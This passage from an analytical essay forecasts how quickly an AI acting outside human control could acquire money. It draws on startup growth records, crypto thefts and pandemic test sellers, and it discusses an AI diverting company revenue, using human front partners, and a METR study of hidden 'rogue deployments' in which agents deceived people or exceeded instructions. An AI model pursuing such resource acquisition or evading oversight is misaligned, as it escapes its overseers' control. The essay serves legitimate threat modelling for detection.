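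Innova could at least take its dispute to court. An AI without a legal identity couldn't sue a partner who kept its money, and the partner could threaten to report it. The AI might prevent such theft and threats by paying its partners well or by keeping direct control of some accounts. Either way, a business in a partner's name could grow at record speed while the AI controlled only part of the proceeds.

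An AI already working inside a large company wouldn't have to grow a business. A thousandth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about $17 million, nearly as much as the AI in the Cursor example would have after a year. The limit would be how much the AI could divert before someone noticed, which growth records don't help estimate.

METR provides some evidence on how well AI agents could escape notice. In early 2026 it studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

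METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion may soon be out of date. It also found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The premise about missing supports therefore holds only for an AI that acts alone. An AI with a capable human partner is much closer to an ordinary startup, so a forecaster should remove the handicap and use an m of at least 1.

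### Money that doesn't come from sales

Thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on or about 21 February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). No software or crypto company is known to have earned that much in its first year. Even Binance claimed a first-year profit of only about $508 million.

Two sellers of COVID-19 tests came closer to the amount stolen or exceeded it. The Los Angeles Times quotes an estimate that Innova's British contracts were worth at least $2.7 billion by July 2021, ten months after the first contract. Another startup, Curative, had grossed $1 billion or more from its tests by then. So the theft exceeded the early revenue of every company that a forecaster would normally list among fast-growing startups, but not that of every startup.

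Records for theft have been an even worse guide to the future than records for sales. The table shows each theft that set a record, using the amounts in Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026).

| Date | Company | Amount stolen | Increase on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | Mt. Gox | Close to $500 million | |
| January 2018 | Coincheck | $530 million | About 6% |
| August 2021 | Poly Network | $610 million | 15% |
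| February 2025 | Bybit | $1.5 billion | 146% |
| October 2026 | Binance | $6.3 billion | 320% |

The record rose by only about a fifth between 2014 and 2021, then tenfold by 2026. A forecaster in 2024 who doubled the old record to be safe would have set a ceiling of $1.2 billion, which both later thefts exceeded. The formula k/(n + k) gives the chance that a record will be broken, but not by how much.

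A thief might not keep what it steals. By mid-November 2026 the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the Binance money, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). That left the thieves with at most about $3.6 billion. The people who robbed Poly Network returned nearly everything they took.

The FBI attributes the Bybit and Binance thefts to the same North Korean group. The thefts show that a group can get more than $1 billion very quickly without the customers, investors or good reputation that an AI would lack. They don't show how much an AI acting alone could steal, because this group has a government behind it, trained staff and a country where foreign police can't arrest them.

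Lawful money can also arrive faster than sales revenue. Pump.fun raised at least $500 million in 12 minutes by selling tokens, and the founder of Base44 sold his company for $80 million after six months. Both had first built something that customers were paying for, so the sales records still help estimate how soon an AI could reach that point, but they don't limit how much a buyer or investor would then pay. Adding a fixed allowance for other income wouldn't correct for this, because the amounts vary so widely. A forecaster should estimate theft, investment and sales separately.

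### The ceiling may be far too high

The record pace could also greatly overstate what an AI would achieve, because even very successful companies seldom grow nearly that fast. Epoch AI calculated that the seven US companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue fastest had a median growth rate of 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, revenue takes more than two and a half years to double. You and Bye call it extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue to grow by over 100% a year.

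Most companies don't grow that much, and an AI might do worse than most, given that the shop and café lost money. An AI would also keep only part of its revenue. At a 25% gross margin, even one that matched Cursor's growth would have at most about $5 million after a year.

Innova is again an exception. Conn and Scott report that Huang said his business made $2 billion (£1.6 billion) in profit from British contracts worth about £4.3 billion, or 37 pence for every pound. It could keep so much because it sold a scarce product to a buyer in a hurry.

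This criticism doesn't make the upper bound false, because a bound can be loose and still be correct. How much the looseness matters depends on what the forecast is for. Someone deciding how quickly banks and developers need to detect an escaped AI should plan for one that gains resources unusually fast, because a detection system designed for the average case would react too late.

An estimate of how likely an AI is to make $100 million in a year should account for companies that grew slowly as well as the record holders. The record shouldn't be treated as the expected result, because an ordinary newcomer achieves it only about once in 10,000 attempts.

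### Three uses of the records

The records don't set a hard limit on how fast an AI could gain resources. Companies have broken them repeatedly, and Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook sceptical forecasts based on earlier companies' growth. A hard limit has to come from something other than past performance, such as how much customers could spend. By You and Bye's estimate, AI revenue is already around a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would equal the whole economy in about six years, so growth has to slow before then. But that limit is too high to help decide whether an AI could make $100 million by the summer.

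The records work much better as a rough ceiling on lawful sales by one new business. Allowing for one more improvement as large as Lovable's, that ceiling is a $100 million run rate a little over five months after the first sale. Binance and Innova grew faster, but Binance broke the law as it grew and Innova needed a pandemic. The ceiling therefore doesn't cover an AI that ignores the law or happens to have what a government needs in an emergency. It also doesn't cover an AI with many businesses.

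This ceiling needs regular revision. Once the total number of startups ever founded has doubled, there is at least a 50% chance that one of the new ones has beaten the old record, even if startups have not improved. Better AI models arrive every few months, so a ceiling more than a year old is probably unreliable.

A forecaster can also use the records as a starting estimate and then adjust it. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI. It started with how other companies had grown, then considered how fast OpenAI was already growing, the trend towards faster records, and how much revenue its products could plausibly bring in. For an AI, a forecaster would adjust for things like its speed, its lack of a legal identity and any people helping it.

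The choice of starting point can easily matter more than the adjustments. Lovable took eight months to reach $100 million. Growing from $1 million to $100 million would take more than three years at the first-year pace of the median consumer startup in Moore and Andrusko's sample. Halving the median startup's time to account for an AI's faster work would still leave well over a year and a half, and adding two months to Lovable's time for customers' checks would bring it to only ten months.

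A typical startup is therefore the better starting point for estimating how long an AI acting alone would probably take to gain resources, while the record is better for estimating the shortest time it might conceivably take. A forecast that uses both could put most of the probability on the AI taking years or failing, and a small share on it succeeding in a few months.
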